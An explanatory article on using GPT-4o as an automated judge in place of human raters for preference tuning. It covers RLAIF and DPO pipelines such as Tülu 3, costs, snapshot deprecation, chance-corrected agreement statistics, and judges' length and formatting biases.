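# GPT-4o as a Substitute for Human Raters in Preference-Tuning Experiments: What Its Labels Measure

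## How GPT-4o came to replace human raters, and the argument for it

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training that relies on comparisons rather than correct answers. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, then records which response is better. This record is called a preference label. Training on many thousands of labels makes a model more likely to write the kind of response that raters preferred. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses human raters and became famous with ChatGPT.

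In much of the research published since 2023, a language model compares the responses instead of a person. Researchers give it the prompt and the responses, with written instructions to rate them or pick one, and treat its output as the label. A language model used this way is called a judge, and RLHF with a judge's labels is called RLAIF, with "AI" replacing "human". From 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o was a common judge. Papers that use a judge often draw conclusions about preference tuning in general, including how models learn from people. Those conclusions hold only if the judge's labels can stand in for human ones.

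### From labels to a tuned model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic procedure in three steps. First, a team trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, it collects preference labels and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. In the book's chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert explains that comparisons suit this purpose because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models. The winning response only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be wrong.

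The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model scores response A at r_A and response B at r_B, the probability that A wins is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The gap is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73 comparisons out of 100. Only the gap counts, and scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. (Leaderboards of chat models use the same relation on another scale: Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, from Lambert's newsletter, equates a lead of 200 Elo points with a win probability of about 76%.)

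Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels more probable, by minimizing −ln P of the recorded winner. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B, so an unexpected label changes the scores more than an expected one, whether or not it is right. The gap between the scores also depends on how often raters disagree. If people split 73 to 27 over such a pair, the best-fitting gap is 1.0, but if a judge always picks A, a larger gap always fits better, and training keeps widening it until something else stops it.

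Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and calculates a response's reward from the language model's own probabilities, as β · ln(p_new / p_old). Here p_old is the probability the starting model assigns to the response, p_new is the probability under the model in training, and β is a constant that controls how far the two models may drift apart. This reward replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry formula, while the formula itself and the labels stay the same. DPO is simpler to run and takes less compute, and the rater's taste reaches the tuned model only through the labels.

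### Three jobs for one judge

Besides labeling the training pairs, a judge can choose among training runs. A team might train a dozen versions of a model with different settings and keep the one whose responses the judge picks most often. The judge can also score the finished model, usually by its win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the model's response over a fixed reference model's.

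The effect of a judge's error depends on whether GPT-4o is labeling training data, selecting among runs, or scoring the final model. One wrong training label among thousands may have no visible effect on the tuned model unless the errors run in one direction. Errors matter more in selection, because the run the judge rates best out of twelve is partly the one whose quirks happen to suit the judge. In final scoring, the judge's errors directly affect the published number. A paper that reports "GPT-4o as judge" without saying which of these jobs GPT-4o did omits information readers need to assess how its errors affect the results.

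### From Constitutional AI to Tülu 3

Anthropic started the practice in 2022 with Constitutional AI. A language model read two responses and picked the one that better fitted a principle from a written list, the "constitution". These labels covered harmlessness, while people still provided the labels for helpfulness. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the textbook, calls Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF and credits the paper with the term RLAIF.

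Models before GPT-4 were not reliable enough for most researchers to use as judges. That changed in 2023, when Ganqu Cui and colleagues released UltraFeedback, a dataset whose ratings all came from GPT-4. According to SourcePulse's *UltraFeedback by OpenBMB*, it holds 64,000 prompts and 256,000 responses from 17 language models, or four responses per prompt, with ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Anyone with a few graphics processors could now download the labels and run DPO, and many people did so.

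The Allen Institute for AI adopted this design, with GPT-4o as the judge, for Tülu 3, a family of open models it released in November 2024. Lambert was one of the developers. Tülu 3 is the standard example of a model tuned on GPT-4o's preferences because the team published the data, code and recipe.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version starts from 271,000 prompts. For each prompt, the pipeline collects four responses from a pool of language models. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) counts 22 models in that pool, including GPT-4o, so the judge sometimes rates its own responses. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 rates every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The pipeline then averages each response's four ratings. If the averages are 4.75,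 4.25, 4.0 and 3.25, the response with 4.75 becomes the "chosen" one, the pipeline picks one of the other three as the "rejected" one, and DPO receives only that pair and its order.

This procedure averages GPT-4o's ratings of each response and labels the one with the higher average as preferred, whereas a human rater would be asked directly which response is better. The people who designed the procedure, rather than GPT-4o, chose to weight honesty and helpfulness equally. The label also omits the size of the difference, so a pair with averages of 4.75 and 4.25 gets the same label as a pair with averages of 4.75 and 3.25.

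The tuning works, at least on the measures in use. Geng and colleagues report that the model's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 before DPO to 63.0 after it. Ten of the benchmarks rely on answer keys or automatic checks. The other, AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model to compare responses, and it shows by far the largest gain, from 12.2 to 32.8. The model could have made this gain by becoming much better at open-ended conversation or by picking up tastes that language-model judges share, and the score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

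### Price, delay and scarcity

The most obvious reason to replace human raters is cost. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated raters with OpenAI's models for $6 per 1,000 comparisons and estimated that crowdworkers would cost 50 times as much, about $300. Later estimates show a wider gap. At the start of 2025, Interconnects put a human preference at $5 to $20 and an AI label at under one cent. Lambert's 2026 textbook gives $1 or more per human label, sometimes above $10, and less than a cent for GPT-4o. The human figures probably differ so much because *AlpacaFarm*'s is for crowdworkers judging short answers, while the later ones are for professional labeling firms.

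Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000. The ratings covered 271,000 prompts with four responses each, so each rated response cost a little under one cent, which fits the other estimates. One human comparison per prompt would have cost about $81,000 at the 2023 crowdworker price and between $1.4 million and $5.4 million at early 2025 prices. Lambert estimates that the entire project, which bought no human data, cost more than $1 million. Human labels at the 2025 prices would have more than doubled that.

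Delay matters about as much, because labels are most useful for training when they compare responses from the model being trained or a close relative. A team that changes its model therefore wants fresh labels. An LLM judge can produce them in an afternoon or a few days. Lambert describes a typical contract with a labeling firm as providing weekly batches over six weeks, at around $500,000 for a small order, with much of the early data unusable. Buyers must book annotators with scarce skills, such as mathematics, weeks ahead. The default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

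That last clause helps explain why there is so little human data to borrow. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent human datasets released for models. A university group that wants to study preference tuning can reuse one of a few human datasets, but these may not match its model, so the group often has to either use GPT-4o's labels or not do the study.

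Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic work finds that AI labels perform comparably. The laboratories' practice is weak evidence against substitution, because they may be paying for finer control over their products that academic benchmarks do not measure, or they may be paying out of habit. No published study shows which explanation is right.

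### Which GPT-4o, and for how long

GPT-4o is a general-purpose model for text, images and audio that OpenAI released in May 2024. Researchers cannot download it, so their programs send prompts to OpenAI's computers through an API. It exists in fixed, dated versions called snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Two snapshots can rate the same pair of responses differently, so the name "GPT-4o" without a date doesn't fully identify the judge.

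As of December 2026, two of the three dated snapshots of GPT-4o's main text model still work, those of 6 August and 20 November 2024. OpenAI will shut both down on 14 January 2027 and recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement. It gave three months' notice, on 14 October, though its stated policy for generally available models is at least six months. An earlier edition of OpenAI's shutdown schedule, *Deprecations*, lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the original snapshot of 13 May 2024. It also lists the shutdown of chatgpt-4o-latest, a name not tied to a fixed snapshot, on 17 February 2026. The GPT-4 snapshots used as judges in older studies were also shut down in 2026, gpt-4-0314 in March and gpt-4-0613, according to the schedule, in October.

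In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available through the API (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers who use the model through an intermediary could still lose access sooner. Users of RWTH Aachen's own service, for example, had access only until 31 March (*Default Model Update*, 2026).

Tülu 3's labels are public, so anyone can still train on them after OpenAI withdraws gpt-4o-2024-08-06. But researchers will no longer be able to use the same judge to label responses from a newer model, test whether swapping the order of two responses changes the verdict, or check a suspicious result on other prompts. OpenAI mentions that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this is unlikely to help a small research group. Human studies have a similar problem because the original raters move on too. However, a human study can describe the population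 its raters came from so that another team can recruit from it, which is not possible with a withdrawn model.

A replacement judge is a different instrument and may not accept the old settings. Many judge set-ups fix the temperature, which controls randomness, or read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, allows neither, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

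A change to a model is harder to notice than a shutdown if the name stays the same. The name chat-latest points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it to a new version on 24 November 2026, the latest of several such moves that year. In September 2026 OpenAI also fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, without renaming either model, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. That fault would not have affected a judge of plain text, but the fix shows that outputs can change under the same name. Researchers whose study spans such a change will have used two different judges without knowing it.

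### The argument in four premises

Few papers defend the use of a judge at length. Most cite an agreement figure and move on. Written out in full, the reasoning they depend on looks like this:

1. GPT-4o agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another.
2. The disagreement that remains does not change what the tuned model learns.
3. The labeled data represent the range of people and of responses that human data would represent.
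4. So a finding that researchers make with GPT-4o's labels is one they would also make with human labels.

The agreement premise comes from Dubois and colleagues, who found that GPT-4, with a single prompt, chose the same response as a human rater in 65% of comparisons, while two human raters matched in 66%. The share of matching choices is called the agreement rate. Their judge was GPT-4 in 2023, so extending the result to GPT-4o needs separate evidence.

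Even a perfect tie on that measure would leave the second premise open, because an agreement rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Some errors are random noise, unrelated to any feature of the responses, while others are systematic bias, which follows a feature such as length. Random noise largely averages out over a big dataset, but a bias toward long responses does not, so the tuned model learns to write at length. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If that is right, a model can learn quite different things from an AI judge's labels than from a person's, even when their agreement rates are identical.

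There is some evidence on the other side. Geng and colleagues paired responses from two small models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labeled the larger model's response the winner. When GPT-4o relabeled the same pairs by the Tülu 3 method, it chose the same winner in 80.5% of them. Training on either set of labels gave nearly the same average over the eleven benchmarks, 63.4 for the size rule and 62.9 for GPT-4o.

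This supports the second premise as far as benchmark averages go, but it also suggests that those averages are a poor way to answer the question. If a rule that never reads the responses does as well as GPT-4o, the score is weak evidence of whose preferences the labels express. Human labels might have led to the same score but a model that people find noticeably different to use. The exception in the results supports this, because the two models did differ on AlpacaEval 2, the only benchmark based on a preference between responses. Practice has since moved partly toward the cheaper size rule. According to Geng and Lambert, the recipe for Olmo 3, released in late 2025, includes some pairs from that rule and forces weak models into the pool that the judge rates.

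The third premise concerns what a preference dataset contains, apart from whether its labels are correct. A human dataset pools the judgments of many people who differ, while GPT-4o's labels all come from one model. The range of responses also matters, because raters can't reward a kind of answer that never appears in a pair. In a pipeline like Tülu 3's, language models write every response.

The fourth premise follows if the other three hold, but researchers can also test it directly by running an experiment twice, once with each kind of label, and comparing the findings. The two sets of labels could differ on many pairs and still rank two training methods in the same order. They could also agree on most pairs and reverse the order, if the methods differ in exactly the feature on which GPT-4o and the raters disagree. How well GPT-4o must stand in for people depends on the finding. It barely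 matters for "DPO on these pairs raises scores in mathematics", because the scores come from an answer key, but "Users will prefer the model tuned by method X" depends on it almost entirely.

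## Agreement with human raters, and what an agreement rate leaves out

The first premise is that the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. Researchers usually support it with two agreement rates, such as Dubois and colleagues' 65% and 66%. Both rates are inflated, because raters who never read the responses would also agree on many comparisons.

### Agreement beyond chance

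An agreement rate with no correction for chance is called raw agreement, or p_o. A coin would match a human rater on half of all two-way choices, so a raw agreement of 65% is only 15 points better than no judgment at all. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_e is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer. If the judge and the rater each choose response A half of the time, they will both choose A by luck in 25% of comparisons and both choose B in another 25%, so p_e is 0.50. A raw agreement of 65% then gives

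κ = (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.30 is what a judge would score by copying the human rater on 30% of pairs and flipping a coin on the rest. Human raters agree with each other on 66% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.32, only slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check videos for a kind of harm that appears in 5% of them, and each marks 5% of the videos at random. They will agree on about 90% of the videos (0.95² + 0.05²), but their expected kappa will be zero.

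Some studies use statistics related to kappa. Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two raters and ordered scales such as 1 to 5, and Gwet's AC2 estimates chance agreement differently. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Why comparison with a majority favors the judge

A judge's score means little without a human baseline, which is the score a person would get on the same test. Many studies instead compare the judge with the majority vote of several raters, but compare each human rater with other individual raters. A majority vote contains fewer mistakes than a single person's choices, so it is easier to match.

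Here are three raters and a judge choosing between responses A and B on four pairs:

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B |
| 2 | A | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | B |

The judge and each rater depart from the majority once, each on a different pair. Any two raters therefore agree on two of the four pairs, or 50%, and the judge agrees with each individual rater at the same rate. The judge agrees with the majority on three of the four pairs, or 75%. A paper that compared this 75% with the 50% agreement between raters would make the judge look much better than people.

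Researchers can make the comparison fair by comparing the judge with single raters, or by holding out each rater in turn and comparing that person with the combined verdict of the others. Holding out a rater works badly with a panel of three, because the remaining two often disagree and leave no majority.

### The 2023 studies with GPT-4

The best-known agreement figure comes from the study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chat models. The researchers collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater in 85% of comparisons, while two human raters agreed with each other in 81%. Many later papers cite this result to justify using a model as a judge.

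The 85% figure excludes ties. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie, so the figure covers only the 859 of 1,343 votes where GPT-4 was consistent and the human rater had a clear preference. With ties included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and a human rater and 63% between two human raters, against a chance level of 33%. A preference-tuning pipeline usually needs a winner for every pair, including the doubtful ones that the 85% excludes.

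The result also depends on the human baseline. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human votes 85% of the time, compared with 90% for an individual rater. The 90% is somewhat too high because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. On the same data, then, GPT-4 is either four points ahead of people or five points behind.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports a smaller check from the same year, using the snapshot gpt-4-0314 and 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students at Stanford. The volunteers compared summaries of Reddit posts. When the two summaries came from methods of similar quality, GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer in 67% or 70% of cases, depending on its prompt, and two volunteers agreed in 65%. When one method was clearly worse, the rates were 85% or 86% for GPT-4 and 87% for two volunteers. The comparison is fair because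 it uses single raters on both sides, and it shows GPT-4 agreeing with volunteers about as often as they agreed with each other. However, it tested GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o, and only on short summaries.

### GPT-4o against experts and crowdworkers

There is less evidence on GPT-4o itself, and it is less consistent. In *PanicToCalm*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2025) built a counseling model for panic attacks and had GPT-4o play a client in the middle of one. GPT-4o scored up to ten candidate responses from the counselor for empathy and directiveness. The researchers then trained the counselor to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one.

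To check these labels, three experts independently chose the better response in each of 50 pairs, without knowing GPT-4o's choice. The majority choice matched GPT-4o's in 88% of the pairs. With only 50 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 94%.

The experts agreed with one another moderately (AC2 = 0.415). If they chose each position about equally often, two experts agreed on roughly 71% of pairs. Comparing 88% with 71% would repeat the mistake in the four-pair example. In a fairer comparison, Lee and colleagues added GPT-4o to the panel as a fourth rater, and the AC2 rose to 0.438. The interval for the experts alone runs from 0.208 to 0.622, so this change is tiny relative to the uncertainty, and GPT-4o agreed with the experts about as well as another expert would have.

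The pairs were also chosen to be easy. Each contained the responses GPT-4o judged best and worst out of as many as ten, so 88% is probably close to the highest agreement it could reach on this task. The figure is relevant to the study, which trained on the same kind of pair, but agreement would likely be lower for two responses of similar quality.

GPT-4o did much worse on video. In *SAFESORA*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 51,691 comparisons in which crowdworkers chose between two AI-generated videos for the same prompt, then had GPT-4o make the same choices. GPT-4o's agreement with them on which video was more helpful was low, and moved toward 50% as the researchers gave the model more frames. Agreement was high on whether a video contained one of twelve kinds of harm.

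Dai and colleagues suggest that one frame is often enough to spot harm, whereas judging movement takes more. GPT-4o saw only still images from the videos, at most ten at a time. Part of the contrast may also arise because each kind of harm was rare. About 76% of the videos had no harm label, and two raters who mostly answer "no" will agree most of the time. The study is a reasonable warning about video but weak evidence about text, where GPT-4o can read everything the human rater reads.

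### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison of judges so far includes GPT-4o. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used one prompt template and set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. GPT-4o's results depend heavily on the benchmark:

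| Benchmark | What the reference labels record | Raw agreement | Kappa | GPT-4o's rank of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons) | Which answer expert raters preferred | 83.2% | 0.451 | 8 |
| JudgeBench (350 pairs) | Which answer is objectively correct | 66.7% | 0.309 | 18 |
| RewardBench (2,981 pairs) | Which response the dataset marks as chosen | 88.3% | 0.745 | 18 |

Norman and colleagues stress the gap between raw agreement and kappa, which was between 34 and 41 points for every judge on MT-Bench. Chance agreement, which they give as the cause, explains only part of this gap. Correcting 83.2% raw agreement for chance on a two-way choice gives a kappa of 0.66, well above the reported 0.451. The rest seems to come from ties, which their raw figure excludes but their kappa apparently includes. With three possible answers and chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.451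 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 63%.

That is also the rate at which two people agreed on the first turn in the original MT-Bench study, with ties included. So a kappa of 0.45 is about what human raters achieve with one another on these questions, even though it looks poor. This may also explain why all 21 judges fall between 0.376 and 0.511, since even an excellent judge can't score much higher than the others if people agree no better than this.

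The shifts in rank are harder to dismiss. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 5th place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, and more than half of the judges moved at least four places between the two. The OpenAI models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have nearly identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but score 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. GPT-4o therefore matches people's preferences about as well as its successors do, but is much worse at telling a correct answer from a wrong one.

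Training sets for preference tuning usually mix both kinds of question. GPT-4o's 83% on MT-Bench does not justify using its labels for mathematics or coding prompts. The JudgeBench figure is more relevant to those prompts, and on that benchmark GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in one pair out of three.

Norman and colleagues also tested whether judges repeat themselves. Papers often report repeatability as a strength, though a judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable and useless. Two of the judges they tested combined high repeatability with a preference for one position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a repeatability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but chose one position in 69% of its comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and chose one position 62.5%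 of the time.

GPT-4o's position bias was modest, with one position winning 54.5% of comparisons. The repeatability results cover 17 judges, but not GPT-4o. The most similar of them, GPT-4o-mini, had a repeatability of 0.959 on MT-Bench, but swapping the order of the responses changed 13% of its verdicts there and 38% on JudgeBench. Running every pair in both orders removes most of this problem but doubles the cost.

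### Contested items

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) found, in three sets of software-engineering ratings, that the apparent advantage of LLM judges on items where people disagree came largely from the way earlier researchers had measured it. On such items, judges appear to match the human consensus better than people match one another, and some researchers have therefore argued that judges are most useful there.

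The clearest case involves commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six volunteers and GPT-4 rated 400 messages on how well each explained the reason for the change. On half of the messages, the highest and lowest human ratings were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-4 seemed to do much better than the volunteers on these contested messages, since its agreement with the median human rating was 0.63 by Krippendorff's alpha, while the volunteers' agreement with one another was 0.40.

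He and colleagues then tested the humans the same way, holding out each volunteer in turn and comparing that person's ratings with the median of the other five. The human score rose from 0.40 to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead shrank from 0.24 to a statistically insignificant 0.06. When they compared GPT-4 with individual volunteers instead, it kept a significant lead of 0.07. Over all 400 messages, the held-out volunteers scored slightly higher than GPT-4, at 0.78 against 0.75.

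On summaries of computer code, the same correction was not enough. Three people had rated each summary, and GPT-4-turbo was the judge. Where all three people gave different scores for how well the summary covered the code, GPT-4-turbo led the matched human baseline by 0.43. But these summaries were selected because the three people disagreed, which guaranteed a low human baseline. Any rater whose scores were not used in the selection would avoid that penalty.

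To check this explanation, He and colleagues held out one human rater, used the other two to determine which summaries were contested, and scored the held-out rater in the judge's place. The held-out rater led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on summaries of Python code, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Because the method also makes an ordinary human rater look better than other humans, it cannot show that a model is better than human raters.

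Across all items, the original judges scored below the matched human baseline in each of the nine comparisons, though the margins varied widely and were not always significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. GPT-4o rated only code readability, where it scored 0.83 on a scale where 0 is random scoring and 1 is the human level. Its interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99 and overlaps with those of much smaller models, so the score is weak evidence of how good GPT-4o is.

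The raters and judges scored items one at a time, so none of these data are preference labels. A judge that scored every item one point too high would agree less with the human raters but still pick the right winner from a pair. The objection to the measurement does carry over to preference data, because it applies to any study that pools its human votes or singles out the items on which its raters disagreed.

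### Where the judge does well

LLM judges are still reliable on clear-cut pairs. In the 2023 MT-Bench data, GPT-4's agreement with human raters rose from 70% when two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was far better. If an experiment compares strong responses with plainly bad ones, using GPT-4o instead of a person probably makes little difference to the labels.

Individual human raters are also a weaker standard than the phrase "human preference" suggests. Suppose two raters agree on 66% of pairs, and each independently makes mistakes at the same rate relative to some underlying consensus. Each then matches that consensus on about 78% of pairs, so more than one human label in five is wrong by this standard. On the same assumptions, a judge that agrees with single raters 65% of the time matches the consensus on about 76% of pairs, nearly as often as a human rater does.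 Hiring several raters per pair is too expensive for most preference datasets, so the realistic alternative to GPT-4o is a single rater.

Researchers who can pay for three human votes per pair can get closer to the consensus, though. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three raters would match it on about 88% of pairs. Running one judge three times doesn't help nearly as much, because a highly repeatable judge makes mostly the same mistakes each time.

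Research in political science offers some support for the judge. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 studies, using 13 language models, 165 crowdworkers and themselves as expert coders. The recent models agreed with the three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and the crowdworkers did substantially worse. The models also tended to disagree on the texts that divided the experts, which suggests that ambiguous texts or instructions were a shared cause. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among people and between people and capable models.

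*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 items and placed 27 in its top tier. The average kappa between two people on these items was 0.801, and GPT-4.1, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4o in the API, scored 0.792. People rarely agree this well about which of two chatbot answers they prefer, so the result mainly shows that good judges can match people on tasks with fairly clear answers. GPT-4o was not among the models in the political science study either.

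Preference tuning often needs labels on pairs that are hard to judge, because two responses from the model in training are often close in quality. On such pairs, 70% agreement with human raters is more realistic than 88%, and the 30% of labels that disagree can greatly affect the result.

### Random errors or a pattern

An agreement rate shows how often two raters disagree, but not whether their disagreements favor one method. In the DPO team's human study, for example, volunteers compared summaries from a model tuned with DPO with summaries from one tuned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and preferred the DPO model's in 58% of comparisons. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers 70% of the time but preferred the DPO model's summaries in only 47% of comparisons, which made PPO the winner. With a second prompt that also asked for a concise summary, agreement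 fell to 67%, but the DPO model's win rate was 54%, much closer to the volunteers' 58%.

According to the published percentages, GPT-4 with the simple prompt disagreed with the volunteers on 30 of every 100 comparisons. For the DPO model's wins to fall from 58 to 47, about 20 of those disagreements had to count against it and only about 10 in its favor. Random errors at the same rate would have turned about 17 of its 58 wins into losses and about 13 of its 42 losses into wins, for a win rate of 53%. On average, random errors of this kind shrink a lead without reversing it, as long as the judge is right more often than wrong.

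With only about 150 pairs of summaries, part of the difference between 47% and 53% could be luck. But the team had noticed that GPT-4, given the simple prompt, systematically preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With either prompt, GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer at least as often as a second volunteer did, which would pass the usual test of the first premise. But it picked the method that people preferred with only one of the prompts.

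## The judge's own tastes, and why scoring with the same judge conceals them

The second premise is that the judge's remaining disagreements with people do not change what the tuned model learns. This can be false if those disagreements correlate with a feature of the responses, such as length.

### Two judges with the same agreement rate

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, people choose the longer one 43 times. Two judges each disagree with the human label on 12 pairs, so both have an agreement rate of 88%.

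One judge errs at random, flipping about 5 of the longer answers' 43 wins and about 7 of the shorter answers' 57, which leaves the longer answers with 45 wins. The other judge's 12 errors all favor the longer answer, so the longer answers finish with 55 wins and the majority preference reverses.

There is a simple formula for the random case. If people prefer an answer with probability p, and the judge flips each label with probability ε, the answer wins with probability

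p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5). As long as ε is below 0.5, the lead shrinks but keeps its sign.

Random noise therefore increases the number of labels needed but doesn't make the result wrong. Detecting the smaller lead just as reliably takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.7 times as many at ε = 0.12 and four times as many at ε = 0.25. More labels don't help with the length-biased judge, because a hundred thousand pairs would still show the longer answer winning 55% of the time, only with a smaller margin of error.

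### How tuning pursues a bias

In the Bradley-Terry model, a judge with a length bias behaves as if it added a term to the reward that people would give:

r_judge = r_human + b × length

Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers by 0.3 in log-odds. The longer answer then wins σ(−0.3), or 43%, of human comparisons. If it is 100 words longer and the judge's length bias adds 0.5 per 100 words, the gap becomes −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 in its favor, and it wins σ(0.2), or 55%, of the judge's comparisons.

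Preference tuning then raises the judge's reward in any way the model can learn, and adding words is an easy one. If each additional 100 words lowers an answer's reward by 0.3 under people's preferences, and the judge shares those preferences but adds 0.5 for the extra length, then adding 300 words raises the judge's reward by 0.6 and lowers people's by 0.9. The judge would prefer the longer answers to the model's original ones in 65% of comparisons, and people would prefer them in 29%.

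Real answers would eventually stop getting longer, because each extra paragraph annoys readers more than the last. Other things being equal, the growth stops when another 100 words would lower people's scores by 0.5, the same amount that the bias adds to the judge's score. People would have preferred it to stop earlier, when another 100 words would leave their scores unchanged. Random errors have no such effect because they don't consistently favor any style of writing, although in a small dataset some will line up with a feature by accident.

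If both answers in a pair have the same length, the term added by the length bias cancels out, so how much the bias distorts the labels depends on the pairs as well as on the judge.

### Length and formatting

Length is the best-known bias of LLM judges, and AlpacaEval has a correction for it. A regression estimates how much the judge's preference varies with the difference in length between two answers, and the corrected score is the win rate it predicts when the lengths are equal. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlpacaEval 2 depends much less on length than the first version did.

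Length bias may have shrunk since then. Norman and colleagues also correlated the verdicts of each of their 21 judges on MT-Bench with the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was 0.003 for GPT-4o and at most 0.010 for any judge, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They caution that this result comes from one prompt template and one way of measuring the bias.

The correlations are low enough to cast doubt on the measure. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, and annotators favored the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. On data like these, a judge that copied people perfectly would show a clear correlation with length. MT-Bench has different questions and answers, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but a correlation near zero doesn't show that a judge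 matches people.

Mikhailov and colleagues ran a more useful test by comparing judges with people on the same pairs. Ten of their twelve judges favored the longer response more often than the annotators did, and the twelve judges favored it 64.9% of the time on average. On overall quality, the judges favored the longer response no more often than the annotators did when the lengths were within 25% of each other, but 9.1 percentage points more often when one response was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses also differ in content, so length may not explain all of this difference. The judges included GPT-4o-mini but not GPT-4o.

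In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested for preferences for length and formatting using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another set, the two answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and the other was plain prose. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it picked the other.

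| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

GPT-4o was close to neutral on padding. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they could distinguish useful length from filler. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The samples are small, but the gap is large, so a team that has to replace GPT-4o can't assume the next judge will treat formatting the same way.

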